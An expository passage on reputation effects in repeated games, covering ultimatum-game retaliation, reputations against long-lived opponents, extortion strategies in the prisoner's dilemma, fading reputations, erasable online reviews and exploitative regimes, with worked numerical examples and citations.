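Suppose proposers think there is a 1% chance that the responder is a type that rejects every offer below 5 and accepts the rest. The counting argument used for the racketeer applies here too. A proposer who offers 5 keeps 5. If she offers 1 and expects a rejection with probability φ, she gets 9(1 − φ) on average, so she offers 1 only if φ is at most 4/9. Offers of 2, 3 and 4 require an even lower φ. Each rejection therefore multiplies the responder's reputation by at least 9/4. Five rejections raise it from 1% to at least 57%, after which no proposer offers less than 5.

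If the possible type instead rejects everything below 9, a proposer who offers 9 keeps only 1. She would rather offer 1 unless she thinks the chance of rejection is above 8/9. Each rejection then raises the responder's reputation by as little as one eighth, so the responder may have to reject 39 offers.

| Lowest offer the type accepts | Most rejections | Guarantee at δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
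|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.19 | 2.91 | 2.99 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.95 | 4.75 | 4.98 |
| 7 | 11 | 2.20 | 6.27 | 6.92 |
| 9 | 39 | below 1 | 6.08 | 8.66 |

These figures assume proposers are sure he will accept an offer that meets the standard. They can't learn this from a record of rejected low offers, because none of those offers met it. In the worst case, they expect every responder except the committed type to reject 5 as well. Offering 5 then looks nearly as hopeless as offering 1, and the limit on rejections rises from five to 178. A responder with δ = 0.999 is still guaranteed about 4.2, but one with δ = 0.99 is guaranteed less than the 1 he could get by accepting everything.

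Retaliation can therefore end the exploitation or reverse it. A responder who copies the type that insists on 5 gets an even split, while one who copies the type that insists on 9 leaves each proposer with 1. If proposers consider both types possible, a very patient responder can count on nearly 9, even if proposers think the fair type is far more likely. A fair outcome therefore depends on proposers believing the responder could be the fair type while ruling out the greedy one.

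Single-round experiments suggest that people think roughly this way. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) reports that about half of all responders reject offers below 30%, and that most proposers offer 40% to 50%. A proposer who knows this has good reason to offer at least 3 of the 10 units in the first round, since an offer of 1 would bring her at most 4.5 on average and an offer of 3 could bring her 7. She has much less reason to suspect that a stranger will turn down 8.

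### Records in the laboratory

Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *The nature of human altruism*, tested whether responders become tougher when later proposers can see their past behavior. Each responder played ten games, each for 10 units and with a new proposer, and stated the smallest offer he would accept. Proposers learned what the responder had previously rejected in only one of the two conditions.

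Without a visible record, responders demanded about 3 units on average. When the same people moved to games with a record, their demands immediately rose to more than 4, so proposers had to offer more. Among people who played with a record first, demands fell when the record was removed. Of the 94 responders, 82% demanded more when they had a record, and the rest demanded about the same.

The first 3 units can't come from concern for reputation, since nobody could see the responder's record. They fit the dislike of unfairness that also led strangers to resist a leader who robbed only one of them. The increase of about 1 unit fits the reputation model, because a responder whose record is visible gives up money now to get better offers later. Fehr and Fischbacher add that people who adjust so quickly must understand the difference between the two conditions, so confusion can't explain why they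 reject low offers when nobody can see their record.

In a separate experiment, Fehr and Fischbacher had ten proposers meet a different responder in each of ten rounds. The proposers also learned, raising their next offer by 7% of the total after a rejection. A responder who rejects an offer therefore helps the next responder even if nobody knows his record, but he has no selfish reason to reject it.

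### Fair offers without foresight

Nowak and colleagues asked whether reputation could produce fair offers among players who don't reason about the future. In their model, successful strategies spread through a population by imitation or inheritance. Each player proposes about as often as they respond, and has a fixed offer *p* and a fixed minimum demand *q*, both as shares of the total.

A simplified version with two possible offers, 4 units or 1, shows how information changes the result. Selfish players offer 1 and accept anything, soft players offer 4 and accept anything, and fair players offer 4 and reject 1. While everyone offers 4, soft and fair players do equally well, so their numbers drift at random. Once soft players are common enough, selfish players can profit from them and eventually take over the population.

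Suppose now that players who offer 4 sometimes discover that a responder will accept less, and so offer such responders 2 units less on average. Fair players then do better than soft ones, which stops the drift. Selfish players can still take over, but only if they start as more than 80% of the population.

In simulations with 100 players and the full range of offers, *p* and *q* stayed close to 0 when nobody learned about earlier deals. As more players heard about each accepted offer, *p* and *q* rose toward one half, with demands slightly below offers.

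Such an even split depends partly on an assumption about demands. Nowak and colleagues allow only strategies with *p* + *q* ≤ 1, so nobody demands more as a responder than they would keep as a proposer. Without this limit, if proposers know exactly what each responder will accept, evolution leads them to offer almost everything. Nowak and colleagues call this complication "perhaps unrealistic", but it matches the type that insists on 9. Information about past deals shifts bargaining power to the responder, so an even split requires something else to keep him from using all of it.

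When the same two people bargain repeatedly, a responder can also lose by being too accommodating. Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, study pairs in which each side responds to the other's last move. One possible responder demands whatever he was last offered, so he rejects the first low offer and accepts later ones. If a fair offer is 5 out of 10 and a low offer is 1, a proposer who always offers 1 gets 0 in the first round and 9 in each later round, for an average of 9δ. This beats the 5 from fair offers when δ is above 5/9, which means the pair can expect more than 2.25 rounds together.

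That calculation helps explain why Mandal and colleagues find a critical relationship length. In shorter relationships, players in both roles can sustain fairness by matching each other's last move. In longer ones, fairness requires responders who always demand an equal share and proposers who adjust to them.

### Why a long-lived opponent is harder to convince

So far only one player has been long-lived. If the opponent is long-lived too, the payoff guarantee can fail even when he is certain of what the other player will do next, because he may fear that the good behaviour will stop once he responds to it.

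Suppose the same customer visits the firm in the product-choice game every week. She thinks there is a 1% chance that the firm always makes high effort, a 2% chance that it is a trapping firm, which makes high effort until she first trusts it and low effort from then on, and a 97% chance that it is normal. In one equilibrium, the normal firm always makes low effort and she never trusts it.

If she did see high effort, she would put the chance that the firm was honest at one third. Waiting would tell her nothing more, because an honest firm and a trapping one behave alike until she trusts them. By continuing to refuse she gets 2 in every round. By trusting the firm she gets 3 now, and then 3 per round if it is honest or 1 if it is not, for an average of

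3 − 4δ/3.

She therefore keeps refusing if her δ is above 3/4. The normal firm gains nothing by copying the honest type, since high effort without trust earns it 0 and low effort earns it 1, so its payoff stays at 1 however patient it is. A customer who visited only once would trust the firm as soon as she expected high effort, because someone else would be caught in the trap.

This failure doesn't arise if the opponent has nothing to lose by responding. Klaus Schmidt (not the Schmidt who analysed the lending experiments) proved in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests* (1993) that the guarantee survives when the long-lived player's best commitment holds the opponent to his minmax payoff. Punishment can't push the opponent below that level, so fear of it can't stop him from responding.

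The tribute game meets Schmidt's condition because a shopkeeper who pays gets 0, which is her minmax payoff. The product-choice game doesn't, because a customer who trusts an honest firm gets 3 and her minmax payoff is 1. Schmidt's theorem therefore protects a reputation for extortion but not one for honesty, since an honest firm's customer is afraid of losing the good treatment it offers.

### How patient the victim is

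Schmidt (1992), the working-paper version, shows that the reputation builder must also be patient enough compared with the opponent. A patient victim has reason to test a threat more often. If a shopkeeper has δ = 0.9 and the racketeer would never fight again after giving way once, his first concession would be worth 10 rounds of takings to her. She would risk one refusal if she put the chance of a fight at 10/11 or less, while a shopkeeper who plays once would refuse only if she put it at 1/2 or less.

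Each fight might then raise the racketeer's reputation by only a tenth. On this rough count, he could need 48 fights instead of six to convince her. With δ = 0.99 he would be sure of only 0.85 per round, but with δ = 0.999 he would be sure of 1.86.

In fact she can't expect such a large prize in equilibrium. Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer (2005), in *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests*, use this to show that the guarantee can survive even when both players are equally patient. A racketeer who sometimes gives way must do as well by giving way as by fighting. Suppose one more fight would convince the shopkeeper to pay forever. Fighting then gives him an average of 3δ − 1. If he gives way he gets 0 now, so his later rounds must average

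(3δ − 1)/δ = 2 − (1 − δ)/δ,

which is 1.99 at δ = 0.99. He can get that much only if she nearly always pays. His concession is therefore worth at most 1.5 rounds of takings to her, however patient she is, and she refuses only if she thinks the chance of a fight is 0.6 or less. A similar argument applies at earlier stages and limits the total number of refusals.

Cripps and colleagues require the best commitment to hold the opponent to minmax and to give the long-lived player the highest payoff that the opponent could ever accept. They also require types other than the normal and committed ones to be rare. The tribute game qualifies, so a racket can persist even when the victim is as patient as the racketeer, provided that the victim has no doubt about what the racketeer wants.

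Without such a conflict of interests, equal patience can destroy a reputation even when both players want the same thing. Cripps and colleagues discuss an example in which each player gets 1 if both choose the good action and 0 otherwise. The opponent can still keep choosing the bad action for a very long time, because he fears that if he tries the good one in a round when the other player happens not to, they will both get 0 from then on. At δ = 0.99, a 1% chance of this is enough to deter him, since trying the good action a round earlier gains him only one round's payoff.

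### Making the threat visible

Opponents hold back in these examples because of punishments they never see. Several results restore the guarantee by changing what opponents can observe or by making the punishments implausible.

Celentani, Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer showed in 1996 that noise can help a player build a reputation against a long-lived opponent. If the reputation builder sees the opponent's actions only imperfectly, it will sometimes react to actions the opponent didn't take. Over time the opponent learns how it responds to every kind of behaviour, and no longer has to guess whether an action he hasn't tried would be punished. Their guarantee still requires the reputation builder to be much more patient than the opponent.

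In *Reputation with Long Run Players*, Atakan and Ekmekci (2008) prove a payoff guarantee for the reputation builder when the players are equally patient and move in turn. If the builder punished the opponent after seeing him choose the good action, the builder would lose a payoff of 1 in that round and a valuable reputation. A normal type would not do this, so the opponent needn't fear it. The result covers the game in which both players want the same thing, but only if the best commitment gives the builder the highest payoff possible while the opponent still gets at least his minmax payoff.

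*Reputation with Long Run Players and Imperfect Observation* (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2009) drops the earlier requirement that players move in turn and assumes instead that the builder sees the opponent's actions with some noise. The noise can be very slight, as long as the builder is never certain what the opponent did.

| Result | Patience of the two players | Main condition | Tribute game | Product-choice game |
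|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | Builder much more patient | Best commitment holds the opponent to minmax | Covered | Not covered |
| Celentani and colleagues | Builder much more patient | Builder sees the opponent's actions with noise | Covered | Covered |
| Cripps and colleagues | Equal | Best commitment is also the builder's best possible outcome | Covered | Not covered |
| Atakan and Ekmekci (2008) | Equal | Players move in turn | Covered | Not covered |
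| Atakan and Ekmekci (2009) | Equal | Builder sees the opponent's actions with noise | Covered | Not covered |

The product-choice game falls outside Atakan and Ekmekci's results because no single action of the firm produces its highest payoff compatible with the customer's minmax. The firm gets that payoff, 2.67, by cheating a long-lived customer in almost two rounds out of three, which leaves her at her minmax payoff.

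A long-lived customer can also end up worse off than a series of short-lived ones. *Reputation with Multiple Opponents, and Commitment Bias in Voting* (Ghosh, 2008) describes a 1997 result by Evans and Thomas in which the customer thinks the firm might be a type that demands a particular sequence of replies and punishes her first failure to comply for one round, her second for two rounds, and so on. If both players are patient and the firm is much more patient than she is, it can secure nearly 2.67, leaving her barely above 1. Against short-lived customers, it could never get more than 2.5.

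The guarantees for equally patient players assume that only one of them might be committed. If both might be, Atakan and Ekmekci find that the game becomes a war of attrition, in which both hold out until one gives in. In one of their examples, each player gets 0 while both hold out, and once one gives in, that player gets 1 per round and the other gets 2. Schmidt's guarantee still holds when both might be committed, as long as one is sufficiently more patient than the other. He notes that the advantage can also go to the player who seems sufficiently more likely to be committed. A family business that seems stubborn enough may therefore outlast an equally patient racketeer.

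### Several long-lived opponents

Ghosh finds that the guarantee can disappear altogether when a reputation builder faces several long-lived opponents who can affect one another's payoffs. Each opponent can then punish the others for giving in.

Suppose a racketeer visits two shopkeepers every week, and that each gains 2 a week by trading with the other. They agree to refuse him, and to stop trading forever if either of them pays. Even against a racketeer who is certain to fight, a shopkeeper who refuses gets −1 + 2 = 1 in every round. If she pays, she gets 2 in that round and 0 in every later one. She refuses when

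1 ≥ 2(1 − δ),

or when δ is at least 1/2. A normal racketeer then does best to give way, and gets 0. No reputation for violence can improve on this, since both shopkeepers would refuse even if they were certain that he would fight. Like guild members who broke a boycott, a shopkeeper who pays loses more at the hands of her own side than she saves.

The result depends on the link between the opponents. Ghosh notes that the usual guarantee still applies to each game if each opponent plays the long-lived player separately and can't affect the others. A racketeer therefore has reason to prefer victims who don't do business with one another. *Competition, Reputation, and Market Power*, an abstract of the same result from the business school CEIBS, adds that the result fits some observations of real markets, where two firms often have unequal shares and three or more have more equal ones.

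### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one player can exploit another without any uncertainty about types. Press and Dyson showed in 2012 how a player who sticks to one rule can control the relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other does. Take a version in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual cheating gives each 1, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. As Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, set out the result, the extorter can enforce

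π_X − 1 = χ(π_Y − 1),

where π_X is the extorter's average payoff, π_Y is the opponent's, and χ is a number above 1. With χ = 3, the extorter gains 3 units over mutual cheating for every unit the opponent gains.

One rule that does this for χ = 3 depends only on the last round. The extorter cooperates with probability 11/13 after both cooperated, 1/2 after the opponent cheated it, 7/26 after it cheated the opponent, and 0 after both cheated. Let *v*₁ be the share of rounds in which both cooperate, *v*₂ the share in which only the opponent cheats, and *v*₃ the share in which only the extorter cheats. In the long run the extorter must cooperate as often in the next round as in the current one, so

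(11/13)*v*₁ + (1/2)*v*₂ + (7/26)*v*₃ = *v*₁ + *v*₂,

which simplifies to 7*v*₃ = 4*v*₁ + 13*v*₂. Writing the two average payoffs in terms of the same shares turns the extortion relation with χ = 3 into exactly this equation. The opponent can change the shares, but it can't break the relation between them.

The opponent therefore maximises both its own payoff and the extorter's by always cooperating. The extorter then cheats in 4 rounds out of 11, so it gets 41/11 (about 3.73) and the opponent gets 21/11 (about 1.91). Compared with the benchmark of (3, 3), this is exploitation, although the opponent is still well above its floor of 1. As χ grows, the opponent's payoff falls toward that floor and the extorter's rises toward 4.33.

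Here one player's strategy is fixed while the other adapts, and the resulting pair of strategies needn't be an equilibrium. If the opponent cooperated unconditionally, the extorter would do better by always cheating. The rule also needs future payoffs to count enough. If both players discount, rules based only on the last round can enforce χ = 3 when δ is at least 9/13 (about 0.69), and the extorter must cheat in the first round. Dimou and McAvoy show that equal payoffs are harder to enforce. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, guarantees equal payoffs only in a game without discounting.

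### Opponents who don't adapt

People don't always give in to extortion. In 2014, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski matched people with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extorters outscored every person they played but earned less than the generous co-players did. People refused to cooperate fully with them, although this lowered their own payoffs too. The relation above shows why such resistance is effective. If χ = 3, a person who accepts 1.5 instead of 1.91 lowers the extorter's payoff from 3.73 to 2.5, less than it would get from mutual cooperation.

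Later experiments made extortion look more profitable. Wang and colleagues found in 2016 that it earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing against a computer. More than half of the extorters earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. People who know their opponent is a program may be less inclined to punish it, and they have no hope of persuading it to change. They may be less willing to give in to an extorter who could still change his mind.

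An opponent can also resist by following a fixed rule of its own. Tit-for-tat equalizes both players' payoffs, and the only equal payoffs that satisfy the extortion relation are (1, 1). This punishes the extorter severely, but the resister also gets only 1.

A generous rule does better. Suppose the opponent cooperates for certain after mutual cooperation, with probability 0.3 after the other player cheats it, 0.8 after it cheats the other, and 0.2 after mutual cheating. By the same method, this enforces

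3 − π_Y = 2(3 − π_X),

so the opponent falls short of 3 by twice as much as the extorter does. It always earns less than a player who tries to exploit it, but the more the extorter demands, the less the extorter gets.

| χ | Extorter against a player who gives in | Player who gives in | Extorter against the generous rule | Generous player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
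| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

An extorter who adjusts χ to raise its own payoff will therefore reduce χ to 1, and both players will get 3. In 2023 Chen and Fu described a class of such strategies, which they called unbending. The outcome depends on which player the other believes can't or won't change, as it did between the responder and the proposers. A generous player who starts to adapt as soon as its payoff falls gives the extorter a reason to keep extorting.

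## Whether reputations wear out

The payoff guarantee for a patient player concerns its average payoff from the first round onward. It doesn't determine what opponents believe much later, or therefore how later opponents fare. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that when opponents see only noisy signals, a reputation for an action against the player's immediate interest eventually disappears. For example, customers who know only how earlier meals turned out eventually become almost certain that a normal firm is normal. This happens in every Nash equilibrium and at any discount factor.

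### Why customers eventually find out

The result needs three assumptions. Every signal must be possible whatever the player does, so that no single bad meal proves low effort. Different mixtures of effort must produce different frequencies of good meals. Opponents must have only one best response to the committed type's action, and the two actions together must not be a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. High effort meets the third condition, because customers who expect it trust the firm, and a trusted firm earns 1 more from low effort.

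Cripps and colleagues give the intuition for equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the firm's current reputation. In these equilibria, a normal firm must choose low effort with some probability in every round. If it were certain to choose high effort, both types would behave alike, and customers would learn nothing about the firm's type from the next meal. The firm's reputation would be the same after a bad meal as after a good one, so it would gain nothing from high effort. Because the two types do behave differently, customers get a little evidence about the firm's type from each meal, and the evidence accumulates.

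The general proof works by contradiction. Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule eventually settle. Suppose the firm is normal, but the probability customers assign to its being committed settles above zero. Customers must then have stopped learning from their meals, which means they expect a normal firm to work as hard as a committed one. One more bad meal will hardly change their minds. The firm has seen everything they have seen, so it knows this and prefers low effort, which contradicts what they expect.

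That last step is harder when the firm doesn't know what its customers have observed. The same three economists extended the result to such cases in *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004). Mailath also reports a stronger version they published in 2007, which rules out equilibria that put off the loss indefinitely. For a given prior and discount factor, there is some round after which a normal firm's reputation stays below 0.1% with probability above 99.9%, whichever equilibrium the players are in.

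The loss can still be slow. Suppose good meals follow high effort 90% of the time and low effort 50% of the time, and customers know that a normal firm chooses low effort in one round out of ten. This firm serves good meals 86% of the time instead of 90%, and the odds that it is committed halve about every 87 rounds. Wolitzky notes that the firm's lapses never stop, though they could be much rarer than in this example.

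Honest trade can continue after the firm loses its reputation. Cripps and colleagues show that play approaches an equilibrium of the game in which customers know the firm is normal. In this example, such a firm can still earn up to 1.75 if customers punish it for bad meals. But withdrawal also becomes possible again, and under a technical condition there is an equilibrium in which play with a normal firm very probably ends in permanent withdrawal. If good meals instead follow high effort only two thirds of the time and low effort one third of the time, withdrawal is the only outcome left. Customers may therefore care a great deal about whether they buy early or late.

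When customers see effort itself, a reputation for constant honesty can last, as in the equilibrium where the firm's reputation stays at 1/91. But a reputation for partial honesty wears out, for example when the committed type makes high effort with probability 3/4. Cripps and colleagues point out that their theorem applies here even though customers see every choice, because each choice is only a noisy sign of that probability.

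It therefore also applies to the type that is honest 51% of the time. A reputation for being that type lets an extremely patient firm earn about 2.49 and leave its customers near their floor. This exploitation is temporary, because a firm that customers know to be normal can earn at most 2. The only exception is a type that is honest exactly half the time, which a normal firm can imitate forever, as in the equilibrium with a private coin toss.

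### Early payoffs and late beliefs

The theorem is consistent with the guarantee that a patient firm earns close to 2, because the two results take limits in a different order. The guarantee fixes customers' prior and lets δ approach 1, whereas Cripps and colleagues fix both the prior and δ and let the number of rounds grow.

A firm with δ = 0.999 gives half the total weight to its first 693 rounds and less than 1% to everything after round 5,000. Its weighted average payoff can therefore be nearly 2 even though almost all its customers arrive after its reputation has gone.

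The guarantee applies again from any later round, with the firm's current reputation in place of the prior. For the kitchen with 90% and 50% good meals, the entropy formula used earlier still guarantees a firm with δ = 0.999 more than 1.75 until its reputation falls to about one in two million. However patient the firm is, its reputation eventually becomes too small for the guarantee to be useful.

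Cripps and colleagues give several reasons to care about distant rounds. An outsider studying a market often doesn't know how long it has been running, and a planner may care about late customers as much as early ones.

### Restraint and retaliation

An honest firm gives up a payoff of 1 every time a customer trusts it, whereas a racketeer whom everyone pays gives up nothing. This suggests that reputations for retaliation should last longer than reputations for restraint. This is an inference from the theorem's assumptions, not part of the theorem.

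All three assumptions fail when every shopkeeper pays. The racketeer never has to fight or concede, so nobody learns which he would have done. His plan to fight and the shopkeepers' plan to pay also form a Nash equilibrium of the single round, even though his threat isn't credible. His reputation therefore doesn't wear out, however long the shopkeepers keep paying.

The nearest published case is Mailath and Samuelson's purchase game, where a similar lack of evidence keeps the firm from building a reputation, though a lack of evidence helps a racketeer who already has the reputation he needs.

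On a real street, some shopkeepers will refuse out of stubbornness or by mistake. Suppose each does so with probability ε, whatever the racketeer has done before. If he fights them all, fighting costs him ε per round on average, and he earns

2(1 − ε) − ε = 2 − 3ε.

If a single concession would lead everyone to refuse from then on, fighting is worthwhile when

δ ≥ 1/(3(1 − ε)).

Giving way instead of refusing would save him 1, so he is as tempted each time as the firm is with each trusting customer. But he faces the temptation only once every 1/ε rounds.

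With these refusals, the argument of Cripps and colleagues applies again, because the racketeer now loses something by fighting and there is something to observe. If later shopkeepers rely on unreliable reports, a reputation for fighting should also wear out, but more slowly than the firm's. Suppose they have a 0.9 chance of hearing that he fought if he did and a 0.5 chance if he gave way, and that a normal racketeer gives way to one refusal in ten. The odds that he is committed then halve every 87 refusals, whereas the firm's halved every 87 rounds.

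The payoffs and thresholds in the table assume that everybody sees what happened, and the last column assumes unreliable reports.

| Long-lived player | Average cost per round | Average payoff | Smallest δ | Rounds for the odds to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racketeer, nobody refuses | 0 | 2 | 0.33 | never |
| Racketeer, 1% refuse | 0.01 | 1.97 | 0.34 | 8,700 |
| Racketeer, 10% refuse | 0.10 | 1.70 | 0.37 | 870 |
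| Racketeer, one third refuse | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 260 |
| Honest firm | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 87 |

The claim that threats outlast restraint therefore has reasonable support when refusals are rare and information is noisy. It has much less support when a third of the street refuses, or when everyone can see what the long-lived player did, since constant honesty can then last too. The speeds in the table also depend on the assumed lapse rate of one in ten. A racketeer who seldom meets a refusal might lapse less often, because each fight protects a longer run of payments.

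Peace doesn't strengthen his reputation either. As the people who remember his last fight move away, his reputation comes to depend on whatever newcomers believe about him.

### When someone new may have taken over

Many reputations seem to last, and Mailath suggests that models should include something that keeps renewing doubt about the long-lived player's type. For example, a restaurant may change owners without its customers knowing. In *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012) studied games in which the long-lived player may be replaced, unobserved, in any round. They found lower bounds on the long-lived player's payoff both at the start and after any history that can occur in equilibrium.

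Let ρ be the chance of a replacement in each round, and μ the chance that a new owner is committed to high effort. However bad the firm's record, customers must put the chance that it is now committed at ρμ or more, since a committed owner may have just taken over. A normal firm can therefore start rebuilding its reputation at any time. According to Wolitzky, the loss relative to the Stackelberg payoff is roughly proportional to

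(1 − δ) |log(ρμ)|.

The logarithm keeps this loss small even when replacements are very rare. Frequent replacements cause a different loss, because customers worry that the hard-working owner behind a good record has already left. Extending the entropy argument to include both effects gives the following guarantees for the kitchen with 90% and 50% good meals, when δ = 0.999 and μ = 1%.

| Chance of a new owner each round | Guaranteed average after any history |
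|---|---|
| 1% | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 1.78 |
| 0.01% | 1.76 |
| One in a million | 1.68 |
| One in ten billion | 1.52 |

Permanent withdrawal, which would give the firm a payoff of 1, is impossible in every row. Ekmekci and colleagues show that the guarantee approaches the Stackelberg payoff as δ approaches 1 and ρ approaches 0 at suitable rates, provided customers consider enough types possible.

The same reasoning ought to apply to a racketeer who has backed down. If shopkeepers think a tougher man may have replaced him, he can start collecting again by fighting the next few who refuse to pay.

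### Cycles of trust and exploitation

Forgetting can also renew a reputation. Wolitzky describes a 2014 model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which short-lived players see only the last *K* rounds and choose how much to trust the long-lived player. The more they trust it, the more it gains from exploiting them. In equilibrium, their trust depends only on how long ago it last exploited anyone. Trust grows gradually until the last *K* rounds contain no exploitation, and then a normal player always exploits again.

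For example, suppose honest dealing earns the firm *x* when customers trust it to degree *x*, exploitation earns it 5*x*, and the record covers four rounds. While its record still shows a lapse, the firm has to be indifferent between exploiting now and waiting. For a very patient firm this requires

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*₀ + 0.8*x*ₖ,

where *x*ₖ is trust after *k* honest rounds since the last lapse. As a share of the trust that a clean record earns, it rises from 30% just after exploitation to 54%, 73%, 88% and finally 100%. If trust at a clean record is 1, a firm that waits for the full cycle averages about 1.49 per round. It would earn the same by exploiting every customer at the lowest level of trust.

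Customers who see a recent lapse know that the firm is normal, but they still trust it to some extent because they expect it to wait for a better opportunity. Customers who see a clean record can't tell a normal firm from a committed one, and these are the customers a normal firm is sure to exploit. The exploitation doesn't end the relationship, because after four honest rounds no customer can see it.

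### Longer memories can weaken punishment

Pei (2024), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, finds that longer memories can make customers easier, not harder, to cheat. In his main example, a seller fills each order with either customised or standard goods, and the buyer decides whether to keep the whole order or return part of it. Buyers know how often the seller supplied each kind in the last *K* rounds, but not the sequence or how long the game has lasted. Some online marketplaces display recent ratings in a similar way.

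The seller's payoff guarantee holds for any record length, even a single round. Customised goods are hard to resell, so supplying them costs the seller less when the buyer keeps them. A seller willing to supply them to distrustful buyers to win back their trust would therefore be even more willing to supply them to buyers who already trust it. Pei uses this to prove that a seller never gains by spoiling a clean record and later restoring it. A clean record then makes another honest round very likely, so buyers keep their orders.

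Liu and Skrzypacz assume the opposite, that cheating pays more when trust is high, which is partly why their model produces cycles. In the product-choice game, high effort costs the firm 1 whether or not customers trust it, so the game falls on the border between the two models' assumptions.

How the buyers fare depends on the length of the record. Suppose the record covers the last *K* rounds, the seller cheats once in every *K* rounds, and buyers keep the order only if they think the chance of customised goods is at least 80%. A buyer who sees one lapse in the record knows that the seller isn't the committed type. But she doesn't know when the lapse happened, so she puts the chance of being cheated at about 1/*K*. With a record of four rounds this is 25%, and she returns part of the order. With ten rounds it is only 10%, so she keeps the order in spite of the lapse, and the seller can go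 on cheating once every ten rounds without punishment.

A longer record shows each lapse to more buyers, but it also gives each of them less reason to act on it. If buyers require a probability *x* of customised goods, Pei finds that the turning point is the smallest whole number at or above

1/(1 − *x*),

which is 5 when *x* is 80%. With any shorter record, a patient seller is honest in nearly all rounds of every equilibrium, and buyers get almost their highest possible payoff. The earlier guarantees covered only the long-lived player, but this one covers the buyers as well. With longer records, there are equilibria in which the seller cheats regularly. The share of rounds in which it can do so is 20% for a five-round record, 11% for nine rounds and 20% again for ten, and it approaches 20% as records grow.

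This protection is fragile when buyers are easy to satisfy. If they require a probability of only one half, as customers do in the product-choice game, even a two-round record is too long for the protection to hold.

### Records that the seller can erase

Online sellers sometimes get bad reviews deleted by bribing customers or threatening to sue them. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, asks what happens to reputations when erasing reviews is cheap. An honest type always supplies good products and never erases reviews. A normal seller chooses its quality in each round and can then erase the review at a cost *c*, which is lower than the cost *g* of supplying good products. Buyers see the remaining reviews but not how many are missing or how long the seller has been in business.

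The seller still has an incentive to build a reputation, and a long enough record of good reviews earns it more than constant honesty with full trust would. But its payoff from the start falls almost to its minmax payoff if it expects to stay in business long enough. In units where the minmax payoff is 0 and trusted honesty earns 1, its average is at most

(1 − δ)*c*/δ,

or about 0.005 when *c* = 0.5 and δ = 0.99. This holds even if the great majority of sellers are honest.

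Two effects together explain this. A seller that can cheaply erase a bad review keeps its current standing without doing good work. Supplying good products is also worthwhile only if each further good review raises the seller's payoff fast enough, and payoffs can't rise forever. With *g* = 1 and the same *c* and δ, a normal seller that erases its bad reviews from the beginning will collect at most 400 good ones.

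The other effect is that a short record becomes suspicious. Suppose sellers stay in business for 100,000 rounds on average, and 900 out of every 1,000 are honest while the other 100 are normal. At any one time, fewer than four of the 900 honest sellers will have under 400 reviews. If all 100 normal sellers have records that short, a buyer who sees such a record should put the chance that the seller is honest at about 3.5%.

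Buyers won't trust records like that, so the supposed equilibrium fails. Some normal sellers must instead reveal themselves at the start by leaving a bad review in place, after which they earn nothing. Since normal sellers are willing to do this, building a reputation can't be worth much more to them than revealing themselves.

In most reputation models, it makes no difference whether a player discounts the future because of impatience or because it may have to leave the game, but this result requires the chance of leaving to be very small relative to the seller's impatience. If the chance of leaving is instead much larger than the seller's impatience, Pei finds that reputations still fail when honest types are rare, but some equilibria give the seller a high payoff when honest types are common.

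Honest sellers could try to make short records less suspicious by disclosing only part of their history, for example half of their reviews. Pei shows that partial disclosure helps only when honest types are likely enough to begin with.

Buyers lose little overall, even though the seller loses nearly all the benefit of its reputation. If the game lasts long enough, the expected sum of their payoffs is close to what they would get if they could see each seller's type. The loss falls on those who arrive early and buy little even from an honest seller, because its record is still too short to convince them.

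Pei cites Nosko and Tadelis's finding that 99.3% of eBay reviews are positive, although far more than 0.7% of buyers are dissatisfied. This gap could arise either because sellers remove bad reviews or because buyers who fear retaliation never post them.

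## When exploitative regimes outlast egalitarian ones

How fast a reputation fades matters only to a long-lived player who needs one. Some exploiters don't need one, and some fair players fail for other reasons. A regime here means a long-lived player's settled treatment of its opponents and their usual response. How long it lasts also depends on whether victims can leave, whether the game can end, where play starts, whose support the exploiter needs, and how well the regime withstands random shocks.

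### Victims who can't leave

If a law made customers in the product-choice game buy the expensive product, low effort would be the firm's only equilibrium choice in both a single round and the repeated game, at any discount factor. The firm would get 3 from low effort whatever its reputation, so it would have no reason to exert high effort to protect one.

British employers once had such a power under the Master and Servant Act of 1823, which let them prosecute manual workers for quitting or for refusing the terms on offer (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2018, *A Theory of Equality Before the Law*). Courts mostly imposed fines, but often had workers whipped or imprisoned. Parliament abolished those two punishments in 1867 and repealed the law in 1875. The threat of punishment lowers the wage a worker will accept. If her best alternative is worth 6 and the punishment for refusing a job would reduce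 that by 4, she will work for as little as 2. Because the courts did the punishing, an individual employer didn't need a reputation for violence.

A ruler may not even need courts. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) imagines pairs of peasants who arrive at the same ripe field. If one claims the harvest and the other gives way, the claimant gets, say, 10 and the other gets 0. If both claim it, they fight and both lose. When the ruler names one of them as the rightful claimant, each does best to obey because each expects the other to. The ruler can therefore charge almost 10 for naming a claimant.

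Two peasants who took turns without a ruler would average 5 each. But a peasant who ignores the ruler gets into a fight with a neighbour, so the regime lasts as long as the peasants agree on who the ruler is, and he needs no soldiers to run it from day to day.

The ability to leave protects customers from exploitation, but it also makes fair dealing fragile because they can leave an honest firm too. This happens to the honest mechanic that Ely and colleagues describe.

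### When the game can end for good

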